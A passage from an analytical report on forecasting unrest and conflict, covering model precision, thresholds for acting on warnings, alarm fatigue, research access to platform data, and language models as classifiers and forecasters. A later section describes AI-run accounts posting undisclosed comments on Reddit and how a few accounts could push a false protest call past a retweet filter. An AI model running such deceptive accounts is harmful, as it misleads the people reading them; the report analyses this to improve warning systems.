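Many of the false alarms were probably followed by instability later than forecast. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth become unstable within five years and nearly 70% within ten. A constant risk of 11% a year would produce almost the same figures, 44% and 69%. The forecast therefore identifies fragile countries but gives very little information about when they will break down. Accuracy fell only to 75% when the researchers used data from four years before, as expected with measures that change slowly.

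That suits outside governments hoping to prevent a coup, since their influence is greatest long before it begins. But the study has no separate precision figure for coups. A coup against a democracy would usually count as an adverse regime change, while one general replacing another usually would not. In the matched samples, the model correctly classified about 88% of adverse regime changes and 80% of civil wars.

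#### Whether the record held up

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that Goldstone and colleagues' measure of factional politics was partly circular, because it included low-level violence such as intimidation at elections. In response, the researchers added separate measures of violence and protest to the model. The effect of regime type hardly changed, which is good evidence that regime type was not merely a stand-in for unrest.

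A harder problem to dismiss is that the researchers chose the four measures using data up to 2003, which included most of the test decade. They held back the later years only afterward, when they estimated the size of each effect.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model on other periods. Its predictive power varied a good deal and peaked in 1995–2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. It did relatively poorly in more recent years, but only partly because the Arab uprisings broke out in autocracies, which the model rated as fairly safe. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in two other models, one of which Chenoweth had helped to write, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. The 7% precision is therefore better read as the model's record in a good decade than as a rate officials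 could have relied on afterwards.

### New wars and returning wars

Forecasts of armed conflict often look much more accurate than this because most outbreaks happen where people were fighting recently. Mueller and Rauh (2021) measured this effect in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*. They defined an outbreak as a month with at least one death from armed conflict after a month with none, and left out months of continuing violence.

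The chance of a new outbreak is close to 40% a month just after fighting stops. It falls to about 0.5% after two years of peace and 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of outbreaks occur within two years of the previous violence. A forecaster who knows only when people last died in fighting can therefore predict most outbreaks, but policymakers will already know about those risks.

Mueller and Rauh tested whether newspaper articles improve forecasts. They collected more than 4 million articles about over 190 countries and used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to measure how much of each country's coverage was about subjects such as terrorism, trade or religion. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimated the chance of an outbreak in the next month. They retrained the model every month from 2005 to 2020, using only information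 available at the time.

| Information used | AUC, all outbreaks | AUC, after ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Overall, conflict history predicts violence better than news does, and adding news to it doesn't improve the predictions. News becomes the better predictor about 30 months after the last violence. After ten years of peace, history is no better than guessing, and all the predictive power comes from news.

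Some of the useful signals were drops in coverage. Before outbreaks in long-peaceful countries, stories about trade and the economy became scarcer, while coverage of terrorism was almost twice as common as in peaceful months. A system that counted only threatening words would have missed the drop in trade and economic stories.

An AUC of 0.79 is impressive for such cases, but with a base rate of 0.2%, most warnings would still be false. If the scores before outbreaks and in quiet months follow bell curves of equal width, an analyst who accepted false alarms in 5% of quiet months would catch about 31% of the outbreaks, and about 1.2% of the warnings would be correct.

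A longer forecast period improves this. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes monthly forecasts published at conflictforecast.org, including one that predicts whether deaths will exceed 0.5 per million inhabitants in any of the next 12 months. For all new outbreaks, precision was above 80% at a recall of just over 50%. For outbreaks after five years of peace, precision was about 20% at a recall of 20%, so four in five warnings were false and the system missed four in five outbreaks.

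Performance held steady from 2010 to 2023, despite the Arab uprisings and the pandemic. Monthly retraining may partly explain why it did not decline as the task force's model did. However, most of these results come from simulated forecasts of past periods, and the researchers tuned the model's settings on some of the same years.

#### What counts as a miss

Two cases show how the definition of an outbreak affects the score. In Lesotho, Mueller and Rauh's risk estimate rose during a political crisis in 2014, and shots were fired on 30 August in what people described as a coup attempt. The conflict database recorded no outbreak, so the warning counted as a false alarm, although an embassy would probably have found it useful. In Belarus, the estimate stayed low until the database recorded an outbreak in August 2020, and then jumped because the country now had a recent history of conflict.

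In Tunisia and Cameroon, the estimated risk was high long before violence began. Under strict monthly scoring, those early warnings count as false alarms, although a government trying to prevent a conflict might have used the time well.

### Forecasts of wars already under way

VIEWS, the Violence Early Warning System, predicts how many people will die in armed conflicts each month. Its organisers have twice invited other researchers to compete on the same task. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that most entries in the first competition did worse on common measures than a rule that always predicted no change. Even very sophisticated models missed outbreaks of violence in previously peaceful places.

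The no-change rule is hard to beat because 87% of country-months have no deaths. In a peaceful country the rule is almost always exactly right, and a model that raises its estimate is almost always penalised. Forecasting only the average number of deaths also hides the risk that matters most, which is a small chance of many deaths. For example, a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2, but only the first should worry a humanitarian agency.

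For the second competition, Hegre and colleagues therefore asked teams to forecast the full range of outcomes with probabilities. Thirteen teams submitted forecasts by late June 2024 for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which helps run VIEWS, put the forecasts on a public dashboard that scored them as the months passed.

Newer algorithms have brought small gains. *Beyond Closed Doors An Open Source AI Framework for Forecasting Armed Conflict* (2025) tested three machine-learning methods on data from VIEWS, conflictforecast.org and its own collection, and found that open-source models could match and slightly exceed the existing benchmarks on the area under the precision-recall curve. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), which presents a neural network called HydraNet, follows the field's custom of using a similar measure, average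 precision, as the main score. Both measures fall as events become rarer, which makes them more informative than AUC, but a score that pools new and continuing conflicts can still be high because of the continuing ones.

The model in *The geometry of conflict* (2026) forecasts deaths only in zones that had some in the previous 12 months. It still captures most future deaths, because active conflicts tend to stay in the same zones, but it cannot predict an outbreak elsewhere. The paper explains that training a model to minimise its average error does little to encourage such predictions, since the reward for predicting a rare outbreak is too small compared with the penalty for being wrong. It suggests scoring models separately on outbreaks in quiet zones and rewarding success there heavily.

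Published forecasts also emphasise continuing conflicts. In December 2025, VIEWS predicted that the deadliest conflicts of 2026 would be in Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, according to a news item on PRIO's *Håvard Hegre* page. People were already fighting in all five places. Such a forecast can help an aid agency decide where to send food, but it doesn't test whether anyone can foresee a new war. Even the size of a continuing war is hard to predict. PRIO (2025) reported that the projected death toll for Sudan had more than doubled in a month, and warned that VIEWS tends to be conservative.

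### Whether platform data would help

Platform data would be most valuable for predicting the new outbreaks that models can't predict from conflict history. To show that the data help, researchers would have to add them to a model that already uses conflict history and news, then check whether it predicts more outbreaks in peaceful countries at the same false positive rate.

None of the 13 teams in the second VIEWS competition listed posts or searches among its model's main features. They relied mostly on past violence, and one team added news topics. Mueller and Rauh tested several other additions to conflict history and news, including political institutions, child mortality, conflicts in neighbouring countries and the prices of 60 commodities, but none consistently improved the forecasts. This shows that a plausible cause of conflict may not be a useful predictor, though it isn't direct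 evidence against platform data, which are faster and more detailed than most of those measures.

Platform data may help somewhat in forecasting civil wars and coups, because posts can come from towns that foreign newspapers rarely mention, and EMBERS found fewer protests when it ran without social media data. But the strongest signal in platform data, the announcement, is missing for civil wars and coups, because people planning a coup or an insurgency need to hide the date, whereas protest organisers need the public to know it.

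Proving a modest improvement would also take a long time. Even with more than 15 years of forecasts for nearly every country, the 95% confidence interval for Mueller and Rauh's AUC of 0.79 runs from 0.71 to 0.86. If adding posts raised the AUC to 0.82, the gain could easily be hard to distinguish from chance. Until a test shows an improvement, an official has no good reason to prefer a platform-based warning of civil war to one based on history and news.

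### When to act

A warning with low precision can still be worth acting on if the action is cheap and the event is terrible. Let p be the chance of the event given the warning, L the loss if it happens, E the share of that loss that the action would avert, and C the cost of acting. Without action, the expected loss is p × L. With action, it is C + p × (1 − E) × L. Acting is better when the second is smaller, which simplifies to

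p × E × L > C

If a warning has the earlier precision of 12% and the action averts 30% of the loss, p × E is 3.6%. For a riot that would do $100 million of damage, the action must cost less than $3.6 million to be worth taking. The 30% is an assumption, and for many actions nobody knows the true value of E. The next table applies the same 30% to the precision of the forecasts above.

| Forecast | Precision | Highest cost worth paying, as a share of the loss |
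|---|---|---|
| Task force model, top fifth of countries | 7% | 2% |
| Illustrative weekly riot warning | 12% | 3.6% |
| conflictforecast.org, after five years of peace | 20% | 6% |
| conflictforecast.org, all new outbreaks | 80% | 24% |

The warnings in the last row may make little difference, even though that row looks best. Most of them are for countries that have only just stopped fighting, where diplomats would usually be working anyway.

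Precision is also an average over strong and weak warnings. If a system gives a probability for each case, and its past probabilities have proved accurate, officials should use that case's probability as p. Under the rule, they should act when p exceeds C / (E × L).

#### A trial of the rule on civil war

Mueller and Rauh applied the same reasoning to their forecasts. They assumed that an outbreak costs $100 billion and that a month of preventive action costs $1 billion and works one time in four. The rule gives a threshold of 1/(0.25 × 100), or 4%. They then searched their forecasts from 2005 to 2020 for the threshold with the lowest total cost and found 4.7%. If prevention works only one time in 20, the rule gives 20%, and the search also found a threshold close to 20%.

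The more effective policy would have led to about 25 interventions a month worldwide. Without intervention, an outbreak would have occurred in 16% of these cases, so the other 84% of interventions would have been unnecessary. On these assumptions, the policy would still have saved $13 trillion overall. The less effective policy would have led to about ten interventions a month and saved $1 trillion.

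These savings depend heavily on the $100 billion. Mueller and Rauh call their assumptions relatively conservative and point out that Syria lost an estimated $226 billion in economic output between 2011 and 2016. But they count an outbreak from a single death, and few outbreaks that small grow into a war like Syria's. If the average loss were $10 billion, the threshold would rise from 4% to 40%, and very few warnings about peaceful countries could reach it.

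A first outbreak of conflict makes later ones far more likely, so preventing it may also prevent years of recurring violence. A new conflict in a peaceful country could therefore do much more harm than one more round of fighting elsewhere. Officials who accept this argument should act on weaker warnings about peaceful countries, though they would still need evidence that their action works.

#### Counting the harm of a false alarm

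C must include the harm a response does when the alarm is false. Suppose a city considers a curfew after the weekly riot warning. Policing it costs $2 million, and a false alarm costs the city another $5 million by closing businesses and confining people who had done nothing wrong. With p at 12%, the expected cost is 2 + 0.88 × 5, or $6.4 million. The expected benefit is still $3.6 million, so the curfew is not justified.

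If K is the cost of acting and H the extra harm when the alarm is false, the threshold becomes

p > (K + H) / (E × L + H)

For the curfew this is 7/35, or 20%. Putting a value on lost liberty is contentious, and a city might reasonably refuse to impose a curfew at a probability this low. But to do the calculation, its officials must at least state how much harm they are willing to do to people in the seven cases out of eight when no riot was coming.

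#### Checking first

A cheap check is worth making at a much lower probability of a riot. Suppose that for $20,000 officers can telephone community leaders, visit the likely meeting place and ask neighbouring forces what they have heard. Even if this alone averted only 1% of the damage, it would be worth doing whenever the chance of a riot exceeded 2%.

The check is worth more than that because it helps separate real threats from false ones. If it confirms 80% of real threats and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones, then over 10,000 weeks it would leave 40 of the 50 correct warnings and about 37 of the 366 false alarms. Precision would rise from 12% to 52%, well above the threshold for a curfew.

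| Policy over 10,000 weeks | Riots met by a curfew | Curfews in quiet weeks | Loss averted | Total cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curfew after every warning | 50 | 366 | $1,500 million | $2,664 million | −$1,164 million |
| Check, then curfew if confirmed | 40 | 37 | $1,200 million | $345 million | +$855 million |

The warning system does more harm than good under the first policy but is well worth having under the second. Under the second policy, the city misses ten riots it would have responded to under the first, but it avoids about 330 unnecessary curfews.

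Checking a warning is useful only if the check uses different information from the warning and there is time to do it. If community leaders are worried because they read the same viral post, their agreement is weak evidence. A day's notice of a march is enough for telephone calls and visits, but when violence starts within minutes of a crowd's arrival, as it did in Southport, the checking has to happen before the crowd arrives.

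### Alarm fatigue

The calculations so far assume that people respond to the hundredth warning as they did to the first. But police officers who have given up several weekends to false alarms may treat the next warning as routine, and residents may ignore a request to stay at home. E then falls even though the forecasts have not got worse.

Suppose each false alarm makes responders 5% less effective, and a correct warning restores their confidence. At a precision of 12%, about seven false alarms precede each correct warning, so E drops from 30% to about 21% by the time a warning is correct. The most the city should spend on acting then falls from 3.6% to 2.5% of the loss. For an event that occurs in 0.1% of weeks, there are 74 false alarms for each correct warning, and responders would retain only about 2% of their original effectiveness. The 5% is invented, and the real figure surely varies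 with how much each alarm demands of responders. But when events are rare, low precision makes a warning less worth acting on both directly and through the fatigue that false alarms cause.

Fatigue also gives each false alarm an unbudgeted cost. In the riot example, a 5% loss of effectiveness at the next real riot costs up to $1.5 million. Adding that to the harm of a false curfew raises the threshold for imposing a curfew from 20% to 23%. An agency that considers each warning separately will ignore this cost and warn too often.

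Sending fewer warnings reduces fatigue but lowers recall. Combining repeated warnings about the same threat has less of a downside, since five messages about one march tire people without adding new information.

Another remedy is to let the probability of an event determine who is warned about it. A small intelligence team could have looked into all of the roughly 800 possible events that British police heard of in summer 2024, if most needed only a telephone call. Cancelling police leave for each one would soon have exhausted officers, and people would soon have started ignoring public alerts if a city had issued them every time.

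Stating the probability may also help. A quiet night makes officials seem wrong if they said "riot expected", but it is the likely outcome if they gave a 12% chance. People can then judge these 12% forecasts by whether riots follow about one in eight of them, provided officials keep a public count that includes the quiet nights.

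## How AI and changing platforms alter the data

The calculations so far treat a system's recall and false positive rate as fixed. Both can change when a platform redesigns its service, restricts access to its data or gains many automated accounts, even if the public behaves the same way. The best-known example concerns influenza and predates the current generation of AI.

### Google Flu Trends

From 2008 to 2015, Google used searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how it worked. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches. They then tested every query separately against figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national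 public health agency, for nine regions. The 45 best matches went into a combined share, Q, which they used to estimate P, the share of doctor visits that involved flu-like illness:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q)

Here logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), and the two β values come from fitting the equation to past data. On 42 weeks held back from the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures and were available one to two weeks sooner.

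The service then missed the first American wave of the 2009 flu pandemic and put the peak of the 2012–13 season three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. During that season, its estimates reached more than double the CDC's. They were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Repeating the CDC's figure from three weeks earlier would have been more accurate.

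Critics blamed overfitting, which means fitting a model to coincidences in past data. Ginsberg and colleagues had compared 50 million queries with only 1,152 weekly flu figures. If those figures had been independent, the best of 50 million unrelated queries would have reached a correlation of only about 0.16 by chance. But flu rises and falls across the whole country every winter, so the figures held much less independent information. With 20 independent figures, the best unrelated query would reach about 0.9.

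Searches about high school basketball, which is played in flu season, were among the 100 queries that best matched the flu data. They were not among the 45 queries finally used, but others that followed winter rather than flu may have been. Testing on the held-back weeks could not reveal this problem because those weeks covered another ordinary winter, but it became clear when a pandemic began in spring.

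The critics' other explanation was that Google had changed its search service. Google reported in 2011 that it was suggesting additional search terms to users, and in 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could lead someone with a cold to search for flu. The evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the 45 queries, but searches for flu treatments rose and fell with the errors. Alarming news coverage may also have contributed, as Ginsberg and colleagues had warned it could, but it is a less convincing explanation for two years of overestimates.

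The searches still contained useful information. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) compared Google's errors with those in the CDC's preliminary figures, the only ones officials had at the time. Google's average squared error was about 2.5 times the CDC's in most seasons and 33 times the CDC's in 2012–13. But a model that corrected Google's estimates with the previous three weeks of data would have reduced Google's error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's preliminary figures.

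#### When the platform changes and society does not

Suppose x is the number of people who are ill, angry or planning to march, and b is the number of posts or searches each of them produces. An analyst sees only the total:

y = b × x

If a redesign makes reposting easier and raises b by 50%, y also rises by 50%, just as it would if there were 50% more angry people.

Flu forecasters can keep correcting for changes in b because they get a new official figure every week. Analysts studying a city that has a riot every two years have no such regular check, so b could drift a long way before anyone noticed. They can partly guard against this by also tracking subjects unrelated to unrest. If posts about unrest, cookery and football all rise by half in the same week, the platform has probably changed.

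### What researchers can still see

EMBERS, the #BlackLivesMatter study and much of the research on the Arab uprisings relied on Twitter data. Twitter, now X, withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The following year Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts on its services. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), Bluesky's data are open to anyone, TikTok requires an application, and X charges unless a request qualifies under European law. In September 2026 a British expert group concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

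Organisers have also moved much of their planning to places that public data never covered. During Nepal's 2025 uprising, protesters debated who should lead an interim government on a Discord server, a group chat community, with more than 100,000 members. An analyst could have joined a server that large, but only after learning it existed. Small invitation-only groups are much harder to find or enter.

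#### Posts that disappear

Old datasets shrink as users delete posts and platforms suspend accounts. Duan, Hemsley and Smith (2023), in *This Tweet Is Unavailable*, checked three week-long collections of #BlackLivesMatter tweets from 2021 and 2022 and found that 37% on average had disappeared within two years. Earlier studies had found losses of 19% after four years for a mixture of events and 33% for the Brexit debate. Anyone who downloaded the tweets again to repeat the study of anger before #BlackLivesMatter surges would therefore get a different set, and there is no reason to think the missing tweets were as angry as the rest.

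The research tools that replaced open access are incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, set up one automated account on Instagram and one on TikTok during election periods and had them view mainly political posts. They saved every post the two feeds displayed, more than 4,000 in total, and then searched for the same posts in the companies' research tools. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

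Most of the Instagram loss came from a rule that excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would have excluded only about 2.5% of the posts. Other gaps are harder to close. Live streams and posts that disappear after a day never appear in either tool. By early March 2025, 23% of the TikTok posts were no longer online. Only 54% of the political posts remained, compared with 79% of the others. These figures come from only two accounts, but the losses are large among political posts, which matter most for predicting unrest.

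The tools are also slow. TikTok videos can take up to 48 hours to appear, and posts from new Meta accounts up to four days. The most reliable signs of protest come only a day or two ahead, so a call to march could reach a researcher after the march had ended. If the platform removed the post before it appeared in the tool, the researcher would never see it. Removals also distort tests on past data, because a model trained on surviving posts misses the most inflammatory ones, which a live system would encounter.

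#### Article 40 in practice

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from services with more than 45 million users in the EU. Regulators added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of these services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Under Article 40(12), researchers apply to the platform itself for public data. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator decides who gets data the public cannot see. This is usually the Irish regulator, because most large platforms have their European base in Ireland.

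Results on the first route vary by company. One tracking project found that X rejected about three-quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three-quarters. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the act, partly over researchers' access to data. The decision also established that a platform can't refuse researchers public data just because they lack an affiliation, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. X then promised to give eligible researchers free access and faster decisions, and to drop its contractual ban on their collecting public posts automatically. The Commission accepted this plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, although the board of national regulators had judged it insufficient, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital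 Services Act* (2026).

The second route had produced no data by September 2026. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Four months later they had approved none, according to a conference talk by the data specialist Katrin Weller that Bruns reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Applicants for non-public data must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interest, meet strict security standards and file a separate request for each platform. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) adds that researchers often need data to win the grant that would pay for the work of requesting it.

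Even when it works well, Article 40 is useful for only some early-warning research. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include threats to public security. A study of riots in France could therefore qualify, but a study of coups in West Africa probably could not. Applications take months, so researchers can use Article 40 to run tests on past data but not to forecast unrest next weekend.

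### Language models as readers of posts

AI can extract more information from the posts that remain available. Keyword searches are imprecise, and in the Chinese study of Weibo, at most half of the posts they found were about an actual event. A language model can use the full text of a post, in dozens of languages, to label it as a call to protest, a news report, a joke or an old story. An analyst can define these categories in ordinary sentences instead of hand-labelling thousands of examples for every country.

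Conclusions can be wrong even when the labels behind them are good. In 2025, Joachim Baumann and colleagues used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. About a third of the conclusions were wrong with the best models of the time, and about half were wrong with small models. Current models should label more accurately, but the choice of model and instructions still gives researchers another way to reach the result they hoped for.

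Small classification errors especially distort counts of rare categories. Suppose people write a million posts a day and 1% of them are calls to protest. A model that finds 90% of the calls and mislabels 1% of everything else will report 9,000 real calls and 9,900 false ones, a total of 18,900. If the company that runs the model updates it so that it mislabels only 0.5%, the total falls to 13,950. Reported calls to protest drop by 26%, even though the real number hasn't changed.

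This is the Google Flu Trends problem again, now in the analyst's own tools. An analyst who knows the two error rates can correct for it:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) gives the correct 1%. But the error rates vary with language and subject, so people have to keep checking new samples by hand. Analysts can also run the new model on old posts to make the series consistent, if they still have the posts. TikTok's terms make this difficult because they require researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever is no longer available.

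Combining several signals into a single number for public mood can hide a sharp rise in stress. In November 2025 Herkulaas Combrink, a researcher at the University of the Free State in South Africa, described his Social Stress Indicator in an article republished by Stuff. It combines how negative posts are, how personal they are and how much people search for the subject. Its trends broadly matched the ratings people gave to three sets of posts. But Combrink says it tends to stay low when stress soars, partly because it weights all three equally. If fear in posts rises sharply while searches barely change, the average hides the rise. The indicator also misses sarcasm, trolling and coded hate. An indicator like this might track a slow loss of confidence in a vaccine, but would be a poor choice for warning of a riot.

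### Language models as forecasters

Language models can also forecast directly. An analyst gives the model recent news and asks for the probability of, say, a violent protest in Lagos within 30 days. The model can take into account causes that a fixed list of measurements would leave out, such as a court ruling due next week.

Testing these forecasts on past events is risky because the model's training data may include the outcome. A model trained on text from 2026 has been trained on accounts of the fall of Nepal's government in September 2025, and instructing it to answer as if it were August 2025 does not remove that information. Giving it only articles from before the event helps less than it seems to, because websites update old pages and search engines rank them using later events. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer, because few people would think to ask whether Nepal's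 prime minister would resign by 10 September if he had not done so.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by asking only about events that have not happened yet. Some of its questions come from ACLED, a database of political violence and protests. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may have closed.

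That score combines questions about conflict with others about topics such as share prices and economic statistics, so it does not show how well a model predicts unrest. A forecaster can also score well on rare events by always giving them a low probability, much as the no-change rule did well on conflict deaths. A more convincing test would have a model issue dated probabilities of an outbreak in every peaceful country each month, with and without platform data.

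### Conversations with AI assistants

People now tell AI assistants things they would not post. Someone might ask how to treat tear gas exposure, whether an employer can dismiss strikers, or how to move savings abroad. Like searches, these questions could reveal worries that people hide in public, but they contain far more detail.

In December 2024 Anthropic published Clio, a method for studying conversations with AI assistants in bulk. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model names the groups and arranges them into broader subjects. Clio drops groups that come from too few users, and employees see the groups instead of the conversations. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose subjects Anthropic already knew, Clio recovered the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy.

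The privacy rule could remove the earliest part of a warning. Suppose a subject appears in the data only once 500 users have raised it. If 50 people raise it in the first week and the number doubles every week, it will stay hidden for more than three weeks. Lowering the threshold would give an earlier warning but make it easier to identify individuals, which would be dangerous if the subject were an illegal protest.

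Assistant data also have the flaw that undermined Google Flu Trends. A new model, a price cut or a feature that suggests follow-up questions would change what people ask. The company would know when it made such a change, but an outsider might not.

There doesn't appear to be a published test of whether particular subjects become more common in conversations with chatbots before unrest, and few outsiders could run one. ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act may eventually help, since it makes the service subject to the data-access rules in Article 40. But conversations are not public, so researchers would have to use the route under which regulators had not yet approved any applications. Until researchers get access, outsiders will have little way to check an AI company's claim that it predicted unrest.

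### When posts no longer come from people

Language models also make it easy to produce posts that look like the work of many different people. In an experiment that became public in 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit debating forum over several months, without telling its members. Older fake accounts often repeated the same text, which made them easier to detect. Language models can give each account its own opinions, spelling and personal history, so filters for copied messages will miss many of them.

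Automated accounts add to the volume of posts and can also distort the indicators of critical slowing down. In the earlier example, the public's posting recovers at a rate of 1.0 per day, with a variance of 0.5 and a lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between one day and the next) of 0.37. If automated accounts send the same number of posts every day, the average rises but the variance and the autocorrelation don't change.

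Now suppose the accounts follow a campaign schedule of two weeks on and two weeks off. If posts are counted in thousands, let the accounts send about 1,400 a day while they are active, which 140 accounts could do with ten posts each. Their output then alternates between 0.7 above and 0.7 below its own average, a variance of about 0.5. Over a 28-day cycle, consecutive days match 26 times and differ twice, so the autocorrelation is (26 − 2)/28, or 0.86. Because the schedule has nothing to do with the public's mood, the variances add and the combined autocorrelation is a weighted average:

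(0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.86) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.61

| Source of posts | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Public alone | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Scheduled accounts alone | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Public and scheduled accounts together | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Public alone, recovering half as fast | 1.0 | 0.61 |

The last two rows are the same. An analyst who looked only at these two indicators would conclude that the public was recovering from shocks half as fast as before, and might warn of an approaching tipping point, even though nobody's behaviour had changed. Automated accounts can also hide a real change. If their output varied at random from day to day, with a variance of 1.0, the autocorrelation in the last row would fall from 0.61 to 0.30, below its value for the calm public.

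It would be harder to distort a measure of how many days angry posting takes to subside after a known event, such as a police shooting. Accounts that post on a fixed schedule do not react to the shooting, so they should not change this number once the analyst has averaged it over several shootings. Accounts instructed to comment on the news would make this measure unreliable too.

#### Agents acting for real users

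Personal agents, AI programs that browse, search and post on a user's behalf, make the distinction between people and machines less clear. The user is real and may well agree with what the agent posts, but one instruction can produce hundreds of actions. Someone who asks for a daily briefing on local politics may set off the same search for "protest" every morning for a year. Timoneda and Wibbels treated steady interest in that word as a sign of an approaching protest, but scheduled briefings would produce the same pattern in any town where enough people used them.

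Agents also make a repost weaker evidence that a person is willing to act. Reposting always took little effort, but it showed that somebody had read the message and chosen to pass it on. If an agent reposts whatever matches its user's views, a cascade can spread through a network before most of the users have seen the message. Counting people instead of actions would help, and platforms could do it better than outsiders because they can often tell which actions came from software. Bekavac and Mayer found that the data Instagram sent to users' browsers included fields that apparently marked AI-generated content, but Meta's research tool left those fields out.

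### False signals and people who know they are watched

Some distortion is deliberate. More than a decade ago, campaigns and companies were already making subjects trend on Twitter because they knew journalists were watching. People have even more reason to manipulate a warning system that can trigger a police deployment. Organisers could announce a false march to draw officers across the city, a government could invent a threat to justify a curfew, and a hostile state could do either to cause confusion. This would not take many accounts. EMBERS's search for planned protests ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets, so one account posting a false announcement and 20 others retweeting it could have got it past that filter.

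Even occasional false signals would make a weak warning system much less precise. The illustrative riot warning, in a city with riots in 1% of weeks, had a false positive rate of 3.7% and a precision of 12%. If someone planted a convincing false call in 5% of quiet weeks, the false positive rate would rise to about 8.5% and precision would fall below 6%.

Calls to protest from fake accounts can bring out real people, so filtering out all such accounts does not fully solve the problem. New or renamed accounts and AI-generated posters helped spread the date of the French protests of 17 October 2026, when about 550,000 people marched. Deleting those posts as inauthentic would have given an analyst a cleaner measure of public opinion but a worse forecast. Analysts therefore need separate counts of what people think and what they are likely to see.

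Real people also change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the 2013 revelations about the American government's mass surveillance. Reading an encyclopedia is legal and nearly private, so people planning an illegal march have much more reason to be careful. They can use code words, delete posts, leave their phones at home or move to closed groups.

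When people move their discussions to private channels, an indicator based on public posts can stay flat just when it should rise. If the number of people planning to march doubles while half of all planners move to private channels, the number visible in public stays the same. The shift is likely to be largest where governments punish organisers most severely. Publishing a warning system can also hide activity, since anyone who learns which words it counts can avoid them.

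## What happens when someone acts on a warning

The rule for acting on a warning depends on E, the share of the loss that the action would avert. The earlier examples assumed E was 30%, but for most real responses nobody has measured it. Platforms have slowed the spread of posts, governments have cut off the internet or deleted calls to protest, and international agencies have tried to prevent wars. They have rarely done so in a way that lets anyone compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise.

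### Facebook in the 2020 American election

Before the 2020 election, Facebook prepared temporary "break the glass" measures for use in an emergency. *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021) gives the company's account of them. One measure limited the distribution of live videos that Facebook's software predicted were about the election. Another automatically removed posts at a lower level of confidence than usual, before any employee had reviewed them. Facebook turned measures on in response to signals such as a jump in posts reported by users, and gradually turned some off as those signals returned to normal.

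In effect, this was an early-warning system that also triggered a response. Removing posts at a lower level of confidence is like lowering a warning threshold, and the harmless posts removed are the false alarms.

The best evidence on the results of acting on a warning comes from González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*. They studied about a billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and the start of February 2021. About 12.1 million of these had at least 100 reshares, and fact-checkers rated about 114,000 of those false. The researchers used public reports to identify two periods of emergency measures, from 9 October to 10 December and from 1 January onwards.

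| Period | Average reshares, false posts | Average reshares, political posts | Average reshares, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9 October | 770 | 735 | 951 |
| First emergency period | 495 | 674 | 928 |
| Measures withdrawn | 572 | 583 | 885 |
| Second emergency period | 534 | 645 | 798 |

The table covers only posts with at least 100 reshares. In the first emergency period, the average false post spread 36% less than before, while the average for all posts barely changed. When Facebook withdrew the measures, false posts spread more widely again even though political posts as a whole spread less. The number of widely shared false posts also rose about tenfold in early to mid-December, when interest in an election would normally fade.

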